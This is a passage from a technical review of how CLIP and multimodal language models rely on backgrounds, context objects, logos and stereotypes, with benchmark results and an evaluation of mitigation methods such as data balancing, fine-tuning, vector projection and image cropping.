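On CounterAnimal, the drop shrinks with each increase in size across three models, but a fourth, between ViT-H/14 and ViT-bigG/14 in size, breaks the pattern slightly with a drop of 13.49 points. OpenAI's models show a similar trend, with a drop of 23.32 points for the smallest ResNet and 13.48 for the largest.

A model whose accuracy drops less on the hard photographs may still rely on backgrounds just as much. ViT-L/14 was wrong on 17.8% of the easy photographs and 33.7% of the hard ones, which is 1.90 times the rate. For ViT-bigG/14, the error rates were 12.4% and 23.0%, a ratio of 1.85. The larger model made about a third fewer errors in both groups, so its accuracy dropped less even though the ratio barely changed.

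Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing each model's accuracy on the hard photographs with the accuracy predicted from its results on the easy ones. They report that larger models still had an advantage, though the error ratios suggest it was small for the LAION-2B models.

The drop can be misleading on its own. In an extreme case, a ViT-B/32 model trained on only 1.4 million pairs had the smallest drop of any model in the study, 0.01 points, but it recognised almost none of the animals on either background.

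### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

The fall from 72.8% to 48.8% between ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 on UrbanCars is too large to be a sampling error. Scores for individual models are multiples of 0.8 points, which implies that each group has about 125 pictures. With an accuracy of $p=0.728$ on $n=125$ pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.728\times 0.272}{125}}\approx 0.04$$

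or 4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two models is about 6 points, so a gap of 24 points is four times as large. The 5.6-point advantage of ViT-bigG/14 over ViT-L/14, on the other hand, could easily be chance.

A more likely explanation is that the two tests ask for different things. In CounterAnimal only the background changes, while the worst group in UrbanCars can have a conflicting object as well. Sarridis and colleagues also calculated the correlation between model size and accuracy separately for different kinds of UrbanCars pictures:

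| Pictures in UrbanCars | Correlation with model size | Correlation with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models do better on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, where only the background conflicts with the label, and they also do better on UrbanCars images of this kind. Most of the apparent disagreement about the effect of size therefore comes from pictures with a conflicting object. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models use context better, which helps when the context agrees with the label but becomes unreliable when several cues contradict it.

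Even on pictures in which both cues conflict with the type of car, average accuracy has a slightly positive correlation with model size, higher than the 0.05 for worst-group accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a model may prefer one answer whatever the background. Suppose a model gets 65% of the conflicting pictures right for both urban and country cars. A small change in its vectors that makes "sedan" and the other urban labels more similar to every picture might raise its accuracy to 90% on urban cars and lower it to 40% on country cars. Its average would still be 65%, but its worst-group accuracy would fall by 25 points, even though it relied on the cues no more than before.

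This could explain why neighbouring models have such different scores and why the wording of the labels matters. A direct test would be to compare each model's accuracy on urban and country cars when the background and object both match. If a model with a low worst-group score also did much worse on one type of car than the other in those images, a preference for certain labels would be part of the problem.

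Results for patch size are more consistent across benchmarks. In seven matched comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, using coarser 32-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points. On CounterAnimal, accuracy fell more from the easy to the hard photographs for ViT-B/32 than for ViT-B/16 with each of the four training datasets tested on both. Part of that difference may arise because the easy and hard photographs were selected using a ViT-B/32 model. On CelebA, patch size had no clear effect, perhaps because a face fills most of the picture.

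### More data

Wang and colleagues conclude that more training data alone doesn't make CLIP more robust. Going from LAION-400M to the five times larger LAION-2B reduced the drop on CounterAnimal from 20.94 to 20.00 points for ViT-B/16, and from 17.59 to 15.96 for ViT-L/14. Sarridis and colleagues, by contrast, found that dataset size predicted robustness better than model size did.

The studies cover different ranges of training data size. Sarridis and colleagues included models trained on very little data, which performed poorly overall. Models trained on a pool of 13 million samples averaged 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% in the worst group of UrbanCars. Models trained on 128 million samples from the same source averaged 40.7% in the worst group of UrbanCars.

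Beyond that, the gains mostly disappear. The UrbanCars averages were 60.3% for LAION-400M, 62.2% for LAION-2B, 62.0% for a pool of about a billion samples and 60.8% for one of 12.8 billion. These averages cover different sets of models, so small differences mean little, but they fit the result from CounterAnimal. More data seems to help a model that has seen too little to recognise the objects, and to make less difference after a few hundred million pairs.

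On CounterAnimal, a ViT-B/16 model trained on 140 million pairs from DataComp had a drop of 21.66 points, compared with 16.12 for a model trained on the full dataset, which is about ten times as large.

### Filtered data

Both teams recommend better filtering, and the evidence from CounterAnimal is stronger because it allows comparisons with the same image encoder:

| Training data | Drop, ViT-B/16 (points) | Drop, ViT-L/14 (points) |
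|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.94 | 17.59 |
| LAION-2B | 20.00 | 15.96 |
| OpenAI | 16.52 | 15.10 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.12 | 9.39 |
| DFN-2B | 14.42 | 10.22 |

DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are the strictly filtered datasets. To build DFN-2B, its developers trained a separate network to pick out good image-caption pairs. Training ViT-L/14 on either one instead of LAION-2B reduced the drop by more than a third, although neither is larger than LAION-2B.

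Like increasing model size, filtering also reduced errors on the easy photographs. But it probably reduced reliance on backgrounds in particular too, which would explain why Rubinstein and colleagues' cut-outs barely changed the gap for the DataComp version of ViT-L/14.

Sarridis and colleagues report that filtering training data improves accuracy on UrbanCars by up to 25 points. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set, averaged 78.7%, while models trained on a similar amount of data from the web archive Common Crawl averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the models also differ in other ways. Most of their other comparisons show no comparable gain. Models trained on DFN-2B averaged 62.8%, against 62.2% for those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Models trained on DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered pool of similar size both averaged 62.0%, even though the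 DataComp models scored 23 points higher on ImageNet.

Which training set works better depends on the image encoder. With ViT-B/32, the model trained on DataComp-1B did 4.4 points better than the one trained on LAION-2B, but with ViT-B/16 it did 6.0 points worse. Filtering probably reduces errors caused by backgrounds, but the UrbanCars results don't show a reliable benefit when two cues conflict at once.

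### Race and gender labels as datasets grow

More data has mixed effects on how CLIP labels people. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues used portraits from the Chicago Face Database to compare 14 models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B. Models trained on LAION-2B, the larger dataset, were less likely to label people as chimpanzees, gorillas or orangutans, but more likely to label them as criminals.

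The effect on crime labels also depended on model size. In the larger ViT-L models, moving to LAION-2B raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B models, it lowered the probability by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. A developer who tested only a small model would have concluded that more data reduced the problem.

Al Sahili and colleagues also found that the effect of model size depends on the training data. A larger encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's models but increased both gender and racial skew in open models. Training the open models on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M increased their bias further. However, skew can also rise because the least affected group gets fewer harmful labels.

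Filtering may even make models less fair. Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training dataset predicted social bias better than a model's architecture did, and that models trained on datasets filtered for high accuracy tended to be more biased. This fits the audit by Hong and colleagues, in which DataComp's filter removed a larger share of captions that mention gay or transgender people. A filter that removes mismatched captions can weaken the link between polar bears and snow while leaving a link between men and technology intact, because a caption that fits a stereotype can still describe its picture accurately.

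### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

A multimodal language model usually consists of an image encoder (often trained like CLIP), a small network that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model, and a language model that writes the answer. The language model could in principle correct a shortcut in the encoder, since it can relate the picture to the question. But it also has its own learned associations, which a familiar object can trigger. To test for this, researchers alter a familiar object so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by showing a rabbit with four ears.

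For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. They asked 16 models to count parts such as ears, legs or wheels in each picture. Fourteen models were open, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

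People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, so the pictures were not ambiguous. This figure overstates how well one person would do, because it is based on the majority answer of 25 people.

Of the models' wrong answers, 77% gave the usual number. Each question had four options, so about a third would have done so if wrong answers had been spread evenly. The models were also much worse at detecting a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added.

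The name of the animal or object in the question didn't cause the errors. For example, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal", so the models must have recognised the parrot in the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average, but blurring also makes a picture harder to interpret, and an unblurred leg or wing can still reveal the animal.

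The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main test, so the results may understate what these models can do. When they repeated the test on four open models with reasoning switched on, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points. Telling the models that some images had been altered raised average accuracy across all 16 models from 49.5% to 53.8%.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in a test that also covers missing parts, everyday products, logos and brain scans. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. In nearly all their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual answer. But the questions mentioned that answer first, pushing the models toward it, so the scores would probably be higher with neutral questions.

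A closer view helped only some of the models. An enlarged view of the relevant part raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the altered pictures by 11.8 points, and cropping the picture raised GPT-5's by 4.5 points. For the six open models, even the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. The researchers had marked the relevant part in advance, but a user's system would have to find it.

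### Altered logos

Logos are a good test of such expectations because each one almost always looks the same. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues changed the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the stripes, circles or other elements.

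In a preliminary check, the models answered every question about the unmodified logos correctly. On the altered logos, their accuracy averaged 6.13%, with 17.57% for shoes and 0.44% for cars. The researchers note that logos are often much smaller on cars than on shoes, so poor visibility may explain some of the errors on cars. In the test by Sun and colleagues, which included altered logos and monograms on fashion items, the eight models gave the usual answer 68.4% of the time.

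These tests show that recognising a brand can override visible details of its logo. The model misjudges the logo itself, whereas in the experiments by Qraitem and colleagues a logo changed how CLIP labelled a person or another object. The tests therefore don't show whether an Adidas logo would make a multimodal model call someone greedy.

The models in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* read brand names into wordless logos and often turned unreadable, stylised lettering into the brand's standard name. Colour made no significant difference to how often they did this, and the rate was only a few percentage points higher for circular logos than for other shapes. A learned association with the brand therefore explains this behaviour better than any simple visual feature.

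### Context cues in ordinary photographs

Altered pictures test what a model has learned about one object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model also uses surrounding objects as cues, as CLIP does with babies and pacifiers. GPT-4 first listed things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. A detection program then ranked real photographs by how clearly each thing was visible.

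The researchers asked each model whether it could see the object, using pictures with the cue and pictures without it. They did this once with photographs that contained the object and once with photographs that didn't. These are average results for COCO, with each object's strongest cue:

| Model | Finds the object, with cue (%) | Finds the object, without cue (%) | Reports an absent object, with cue (%) | Reports an absent object, without cue (%) |
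|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Qwen3.5, from 2026, had smaller gaps on COCO than the older models. But on a selection of ImageNet classes, it reported absent objects in 18.8% of the pictures with the cue, the highest such rate of any model, and in 1.9% of those without. It is therefore hard to say whether newer models rely less on context, and Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their results to rank models.

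Choosing the strongest cue for each object also inflates the gaps. Suppose a model finds an object 90% of the time whatever else is in the picture, and researchers compare 100 pictures with a cue and 100 without it. The measured gap has a standard error of about 4 points. If they test 20 independent cues and keep the one with the largest gap, that gap will be about 8 points on average, even though no cue has any effect. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of real effects, but the typical cue probably has a much smaller effect than the gaps in the table.

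For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then picked out 124 where the error seemed to result from a misleading cue. In one, a person with ski poles is walking, but GPT-4o answered that the person was skiing. The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the 124 questions correctly, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

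Yang and colleagues selected pictures that one strong model got wrong. A score below chance therefore means that models from different companies often make the same mistake on these pictures, not that they do worse than guessing whenever a misleading cue is present. The researchers also generated new pictures with the same cues, which avoids much of this selection. OpenAI's o4-mini got 51.5% of the new pictures right and o3 got 50.0%.

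The researchers also used the generated pictures to check each cue. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on ten pictures with the cue than on ten without it. This filter is weak because a model with a 50% chance of being right on every picture would show such a drop by chance about 13% of the time. With three independent models, the chance that at least one of them would show it is about a third. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect.

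CounterAnimal provides a direct comparison between CLIP and models built on its encoder, though only for older systems. To reduce the cost, Wang and colleagues used 20 possible labels for each animal instead of 1,000:

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 86.38 | 72.12 | 14.26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI, higher resolution | 87.56 | 75.16 | 12.40 |
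| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 47.99 | 39.73 | 8.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 40.06 | 30.09 | 9.97 |

LLaVA-1.5 uses the higher-resolution CLIP encoder. When the background changes, its accuracy drops by 2.4 percentage points less than CLIP's, but it starts from less than half of CLIP's accuracy. LLaVA loses about 25% of its correct answers, compared with about 14% for CLIP, so the smaller drop isn't evidence that the language model made the system more robust.

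### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

Some of the reliance on context is probably already in the image encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an encoder's vectors, without a language model, and found gaps of about 6 points between pictures with and without the cue. The complete Qwen2-VL model had similar gaps. But the classifiers could have learned some of the cues from the labelled pictures they were trained on.

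For counting, the language model seems to be weaker than the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the encoders' output, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The complete models averaged 2.12% on the same kind of question, so the encoders had recorded the extra leg but the models' answers usually didn't reflect it. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models paid less attention to the relevant parts of the image when they gave the usual number.

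A larger language model doesn't reliably solve this. In *CounterCount*, larger open models did better on altered pictures than smaller ones of the same family, except in the Gemma 3 family, where they did worse. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than smaller ones and gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often. The results may conflict partly because a larger model both detects more detail and has learned more about what is usual, and which of these matters more may vary between tests.

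Training on misleading pictures had a much larger effect than model size did. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their generated pictures and tested it on cues absent from its training. Accuracy on the original photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test set contained only about 25 questions. Performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that some of models' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts.

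## Ways of reducing the reliance, and how well they work

A developer can remove a harmful correlation from the training data, train a finished model further, alter the vectors it produces, or change its input pictures and texts. Only the first requires training a model from scratch, which few organisations can afford.

### Balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (*CLIP the Bias*, 2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models at Google DeepMind to test how well balanced data reduces bias. They distinguish representation bias, where one gender appears more often than the other, from association bias, where an occupation appears more often with one gender.

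Their program first looks for gender and occupation in each picture with an image classifier, and in each caption with a word search. It then gives every image-caption pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the pair stays in the training set. The weights have to satisfy two conditions, at least approximately:

$$E[q\,(s-\pi)]=0$$

$$E[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]=0$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, $\pi$ is the share of women the developer wants, and $y$ is 1 if the pair shows a given occupation. The first condition removes representation bias and the second removes association bias.

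Suppose a collection has 600 pictures of men, 180 of them doctors, and 400 pictures of women, 60 of them doctors. With $\pi=0.5$, one solution is to keep all the women, a third of the male doctors and 81% of the other men. That leaves 400 pictures of each gender, with 60 doctors in each set. In the real data, balancing removed about 10% of the pairs.

A second version of the program also separates gender from about 40 objects, such as tools and computers. Without this step, CLIP might still link pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data.

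To measure the effect, the researchers drew one picture of a man and one of a woman and had the model choose which showed, for example, a nurse. The table gives the gap between how often a SigLIP model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test pictures | Original data (points) | Balanced data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
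| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP, everyday photographs | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, balancing reduced how often the model chose one gender from about 69% to about 65%. It therefore removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the largest gap. Balancing might have worked better without the 40 objects, which made association bias worse in the team's CLIP models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions compete with the original ones when no set of weights can satisfy them all.

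Models trained on balanced data could still recognise gender, which they need to tell "father" from "mother". But balancing made the CLIP models worse at matching photographs with captions, and slightly better at recognising objects. The program had discarded many pictures of people, removing about a quarter of the detected adults. More than 40% of the pictures in COCO, one of the caption tests, have captions that mention people, while most ImageNet pictures have no label related to people. When the researchers randomly removed pictures of people instead, they got the same pattern of results.

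The SigLIP model, trained on better-filtered data, did not have this problem. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and it ranked the right COCO caption in its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. The filtering, the loss and the length of training all changed at once, so it isn't clear which of these helped.

Switching to balanced data late in training fixes only part of the problem. When the models trained on balanced data for the last 10% of training, their bias toward "man" over "woman" for pictures that show neither largely disappeared. The association between gender and occupation changed in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, so the researchers recommend using it from the start. They did not test race or crime words. This kind of program can also balance only attributes that someone has listed and a classifier can detect.

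Filtering training data for better captions seems to reduce errors caused by backgrounds, but it does little to reduce those caused by added words and logos. In the 2025 tests by Qraitem and colleagues, models trained on the filtered DataComp collection were only slightly less affected by added words and logos than models trained on LAION data.

### Fine-tuning the finished model

Yang and colleagues, who found that CLIP recognises pacifiers partly by the presence of a baby, also tried to correct such shortcuts by fine-tuning the model (training it further). After identifying a spurious cue, they froze both encoders and trained only the last layers, which convert the encoders' output into the vectors that CLIP compares.

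They add several terms to CLIP's usual loss, all built in the same way. For an example with vector $a_i$, let $b_p$ be the vector of an example in the same group and $b_q$ the vector of an example outside it. Each term averages

$$-\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'}e^{a_i\cdot b_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_q e^{a_i\cdot b_q/\tau}}$$

over such examples, where $\tau$ is a learned scale. This pulls vectors within a group together and pushes other vectors away. Two terms define the groups by label. A further term defines them by the cue, so that waterbirds on land, for example, move away from landbirds on land. The cue term can use either image vectors or text vectors, and the text version doesn't require anyone to label the cue in each training picture.

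These are the results on Waterbirds, in percent:

| Training | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 90.8 | 44.9 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| Ordinary supervised | 93.5 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 58.1 |
| CLIP's usual loss | 81.3 | 77.1 | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| Group DRO | 83.3 | 73.7 | 94.1 | 90.8 |
| Added terms, cue in text | 84.7 | 77.5 | 97.1 | 89.7 |
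| Added terms, cue in image | 83.2 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 90.5 |

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, uses group labels to minimise the loss in the worst group. The paper's headline result is that its own method beats supervised training by 23 and 32 points in the worst groups with the same average accuracy, but for ResNet-50 average accuracy was about nine points lower. Most of the worst-group gain came from fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss, and the added terms contributed less than one point.

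The added loss terms had a clearer effect on heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model. These maps overlapped with the bird more than they did after fine-tuning with the usual loss. This suggests that the model relied more on the bird, although such maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

The usual loss did well here, although in ColoredCOCO it made CLIP depend almost entirely on colour. One possible reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on a validation set was highest, whereas Wang and colleagues chose their settings on pictures with the usual colours. The frozen encoders may also have helped. Stopping at the highest worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation pictures, so even the text version of the method needs them.

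Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter (2022) is a small network added to CLIP and trained to bring vectors with the same label closer together. It needs labels for the birds but not for the backgrounds. With a ResNet-50 encoder, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.7%, compared with 39.6% for CLIP without additional training, according to *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023). However, the developer has to collect labelled pictures and train a new adapter for each task, which gives up much of the convenience of zero-shot classification.

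Fine-tuning can also create a shortcut that CLIP didn't have. An ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's vectors to recognise hair colour in CelebA had an average accuracy of 94.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was 11.9%, far below the 75.9% that CLIP reached without this training. Like other classifiers trained on CelebA, it had probably learned to rely on gender.

### Removing a direction from the vectors

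Chuang and colleagues change only the text vectors and need neither pictures nor training. They describe the cue in words, for example "a photo with a land background" and "a photo with a water background", and encode these phrases. If the resulting vectors are the columns of a matrix $A$, then

$$P_0=I-A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$$

is the matrix that removes their directions. Multiplying a label's vector $z$ by $P_0$ leaves only the part of $z$ at right angles to every phrase about the cue. For a single phrase with vector $a$ of length 1, the result is $z-(a\cdot z)\,a$.

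In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate describes the bird and the second the background, with positive numbers for land and negative numbers for water. Let the vector for "landbird" be $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the one for "waterbird" $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. A picture of a landbird over water has the vector $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. Its dot product is $0.36-0.64=-0.28$ with "landbird" and $+0.28$ with "waterbird", so CLIP chooses the wrong label. Removing the background direction $(0,\,1)$ from the label vectors leaves $(0.6,\,0)$ and $(-0.6,\,0)$. The dot products are then $0.36$ and $-0.36$, so CLIP correctly chooses "landbird".

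The same step loses information when the background is useful evidence. If a distant bird over water is too small to identify, the picture vector might be $(0,\,-1)$. Before the projection, CLIP would sensibly guess "waterbird", but afterwards both labels score 0. Similarly, when Dai and Joshi erased the scenery from Waterbirds images, CLIP recognised fewer of the waterbirds that had been on water.

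Projection can also remove information about the bird itself if the phrase for the cue carries some of that information. If "land background" had the same vector as "landbird", nothing would be left of the label. In CLIP, the label for landbirds had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the phrase for land, so removing that direction alone takes away $0.75^2$, or about 56%, of the label vector's squared length. Part of this is probably content that all short captions share, which doesn't help to choose between labels anyway.

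To find the cue's direction more precisely, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of texts that differ only in the cue, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After the projection, the two vectors of each pair should be nearly equal. If $d_k$ is the difference between the vectors of pair $k$, $n$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ sets how strictly the condition applies, the best matrix is

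$$P^*=P_0\left(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k\,d_k^T\right)^{-1}$$

The new factor shrinks components along the directions in which the pairs differ. If $\lambda=1000$ and there is one pair, whose vectors are 0.5 apart, it divides the component along their difference by $1+1000\times 0.5^2=251$.

These are the results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, in percent:

| Text vectors | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
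|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.3 | 39.6 | 82.3 | 75.9 |
| Projection only | 83.6 | 48.1 | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Projection with text pairs | 78.7 | 74.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 |

On CelebA, projection alone raised average accuracy by four points but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 14, so a developer who checked only the average would have thought it worked. Adding text pairs improved both figures on both datasets. The gains were smaller for the ViT-L/14 encoder, whose worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 68.8% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 76.1% on CelebA. These are good results for a method that needs no training, but the contrastive adapter reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA with the same encoder.

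The method also makes image searches somewhat more even. Chuang and colleagues searched FairFace for ten descriptions such as "a photo of a smart person" and looked at the first 1,000 results. With ViT-L/14, the most over-represented race appeared about 2.2 times as often as it would with equal shares without the method, and about 1.6 times as often with it. The gender imbalance barely changed with that encoder but halved with ViT-B/32.

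*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) is more sceptical about editing vectors. It criticises an earlier method that deletes the dimensions of CLIP's vectors most associated with gender, because this also removes a lot of other information. It also cites research that found that, after a similar correction to word vectors, gender bias remained in the distances between supposedly neutral words.

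A developer can also remove a concept from the picture's vector $h$ instead of the label's. Zaigrajew and colleagues collected up to 500 pictures with the concept and 500 without it, found a direction $v$ that separates them, and replaced $h$ with $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$. They then measured "collateral damage", the accuracy lost on pictures that never contained the concept.

The damage depends heavily on how the direction is found. One test, on DINOv2 rather than CLIP, measured how well a classifier recognised gender in CelebA after 39 other attributes, such as baldness, were removed one at a time. When $v$ was the difference between the average vectors of pictures with and without the attribute, accuracy fell by an average of 15.3 points. When $v$ came from a linear classifier trained to separate the two sets (a support vector machine), it fell by only 0.02 points. A likely reason is that most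 bald people in the pictures are men, so the difference between the averages also contains gender.

The support vector machine's direction, though more careful, doesn't always remove the unwanted cue. In another test, the researchers watermarked pictures of cats with the word "husky" and tried to recover the lost accuracy of a classifier built on SigLIP. The support vector machine's direction left 39% of the loss in place, compared with 11% for the difference between averages. For the word "church" on pictures of goldfish, the figures were 69% and 19%. A developer therefore has to test whether the cue is gone and whether anything else was removed with it.

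### Changing the picture or the prompt

Logos can be dealt with before the picture reaches the encoder. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first takes ten crops of the picture: one from each corner, one from the centre, and a mirror image of each. CLIP scores every crop, and the averages of the ten scores decide the label:

$$p_x=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}M(x_k)$$

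Here $x_k$ is a crop and $M(x_k)$ contains its scores for all the labels.

Suppose CLIP scores "generous" 0.01 higher than "greedy" for a certain face, and a logo in one corner shifts the comparison by 0.02 towards "greedy". "Greedy" then scores higher on the whole picture. If only that corner's crop and its mirror image contain the logo, the average shift over the ten crops is $0.2\times 0.02=0.004$, and "generous" scores higher again. But with such a logo in every corner, eight of the ten crops contain one, the average shift is 0.016, and the defence fails. Large crops would also weaken the defence, because they overlap and several can contain the same logo.

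The second way is to find logos with OWLv2, a detection program, and cover them with black patches. This only works if OWLv2 finds the logo, which could be difficult when the logo is an abstract pattern without letters.

Cropping generally worked better for ImageNet objects, and masking worked better for detecting hateful memes. An object usually fills only part of an ImageNet picture, so most crops still show enough of it. A meme's meaning depends on its words and symbols together, and a crop can cut some of them off. Cropping made the systems miss more hateful memes even when no logos had been added. For negative adjectives about people, the two methods performed about equally well on average, but cropping was better for "selfish" and masking for "arrogant". In some tests, accuracy remained well below its level without logos.

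Both methods rely on the logo being small and separate from what the model has to recognise. Neither can remove a person's race or gender from a portrait, because every useful crop still shows the person and covering the relevant features would cover the face. For people, developers have to change the vectors, the training or the list of labels. OpenAI changed the list when it added "child" as a label.

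The third method mentions the mark in every candidate text and leaves the picture unchanged. If someone has written "cat" on a picture of a dog, the user can compare the picture with "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it" and "a photo of a cat with 'cat' written on it". The written word now matches both texts, so it gives "cat" less of an advantage.

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem and colleagues extended this method to graphics. One program reads any text in the picture, another finds logos, and a description of both goes into the prompt. For LLaVA, a multimodal language model, they instead asked the model to describe any such marks. These descriptions reduced the success rate of the added marks by up to 15%, so a mark that had worked on 90% of pictures would still work on about three quarters. The method helped least with graphics that contain no text,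 probably because a description such as "a red and white circle" matches a logo less exactly than a quoted word matches writing.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

These methods all target particular cues, but real pictures contain many. Li and colleagues tested how targeting some cues affects a model's reliance on the others. They used UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a neighbouring object usually match the type of car, and trained ResNet-50 classifiers, not CLIP models.

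One of the methods, SUBG, discards training pictures until all labelled groups are the same size. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifiers lost when one or both cues conflicted with the car. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Method | Accuracy, usual mix (%) | Loss, background conflicts | Loss, object conflicts | Loss, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
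| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG, both sets of labels | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for the background only, SUBG eliminated the drop in accuracy from a conflicting background but more than tripled the drop from a conflicting object. With labels for the object only, the drop from a conflicting background almost quadrupled. In both cases, the labelled cue no longer helped the classifier during training, but the other cue still matched the car in 95% of the remaining pictures.

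Balancing the background helped overall, raising accuracy on pictures with two conflicting cues from about 28% to 57%. Balancing the object raised it only to about 31%, so the classifier had mostly replaced one shortcut with another.

SUBG can balance both cues if it has labels for both, but then it discards most of the data. The smallest groups have 10 pictures each, so equalising all eight groups leaves 80 of the original 8,000. Losing so much data probably explains why its accuracy fell to 71.1%. Domain-independent training, which also used both sets of labels, kept 89.0% accuracy and lost at most 2.2 points in any kind of conflict.

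When a method infers the cue without labels, the shortcut it reduces can depend on how long it trains its initial classifier. EIIL trains a classifier briefly and treats whatever that classifier learns first as a shortcut. After one pass through UrbanCars, the classifier relies mainly on the background, so EIIL reduced the accuracy loss from a conflicting background to 4.2 points but raised the loss from a conflicting object to 24.7. With two passes, the losses were 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

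Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture. In UrbanCars, one layer is trained on cars with swapped backgrounds and another on cars with swapped objects. An additional layer estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the other layers' answers accordingly. The method needs no labels for the cues, but the developer has to know which cues to alter. UrbanCars is a favourable test for it, because swapping backgrounds and objects produces the same kinds of conflict that the test measures.

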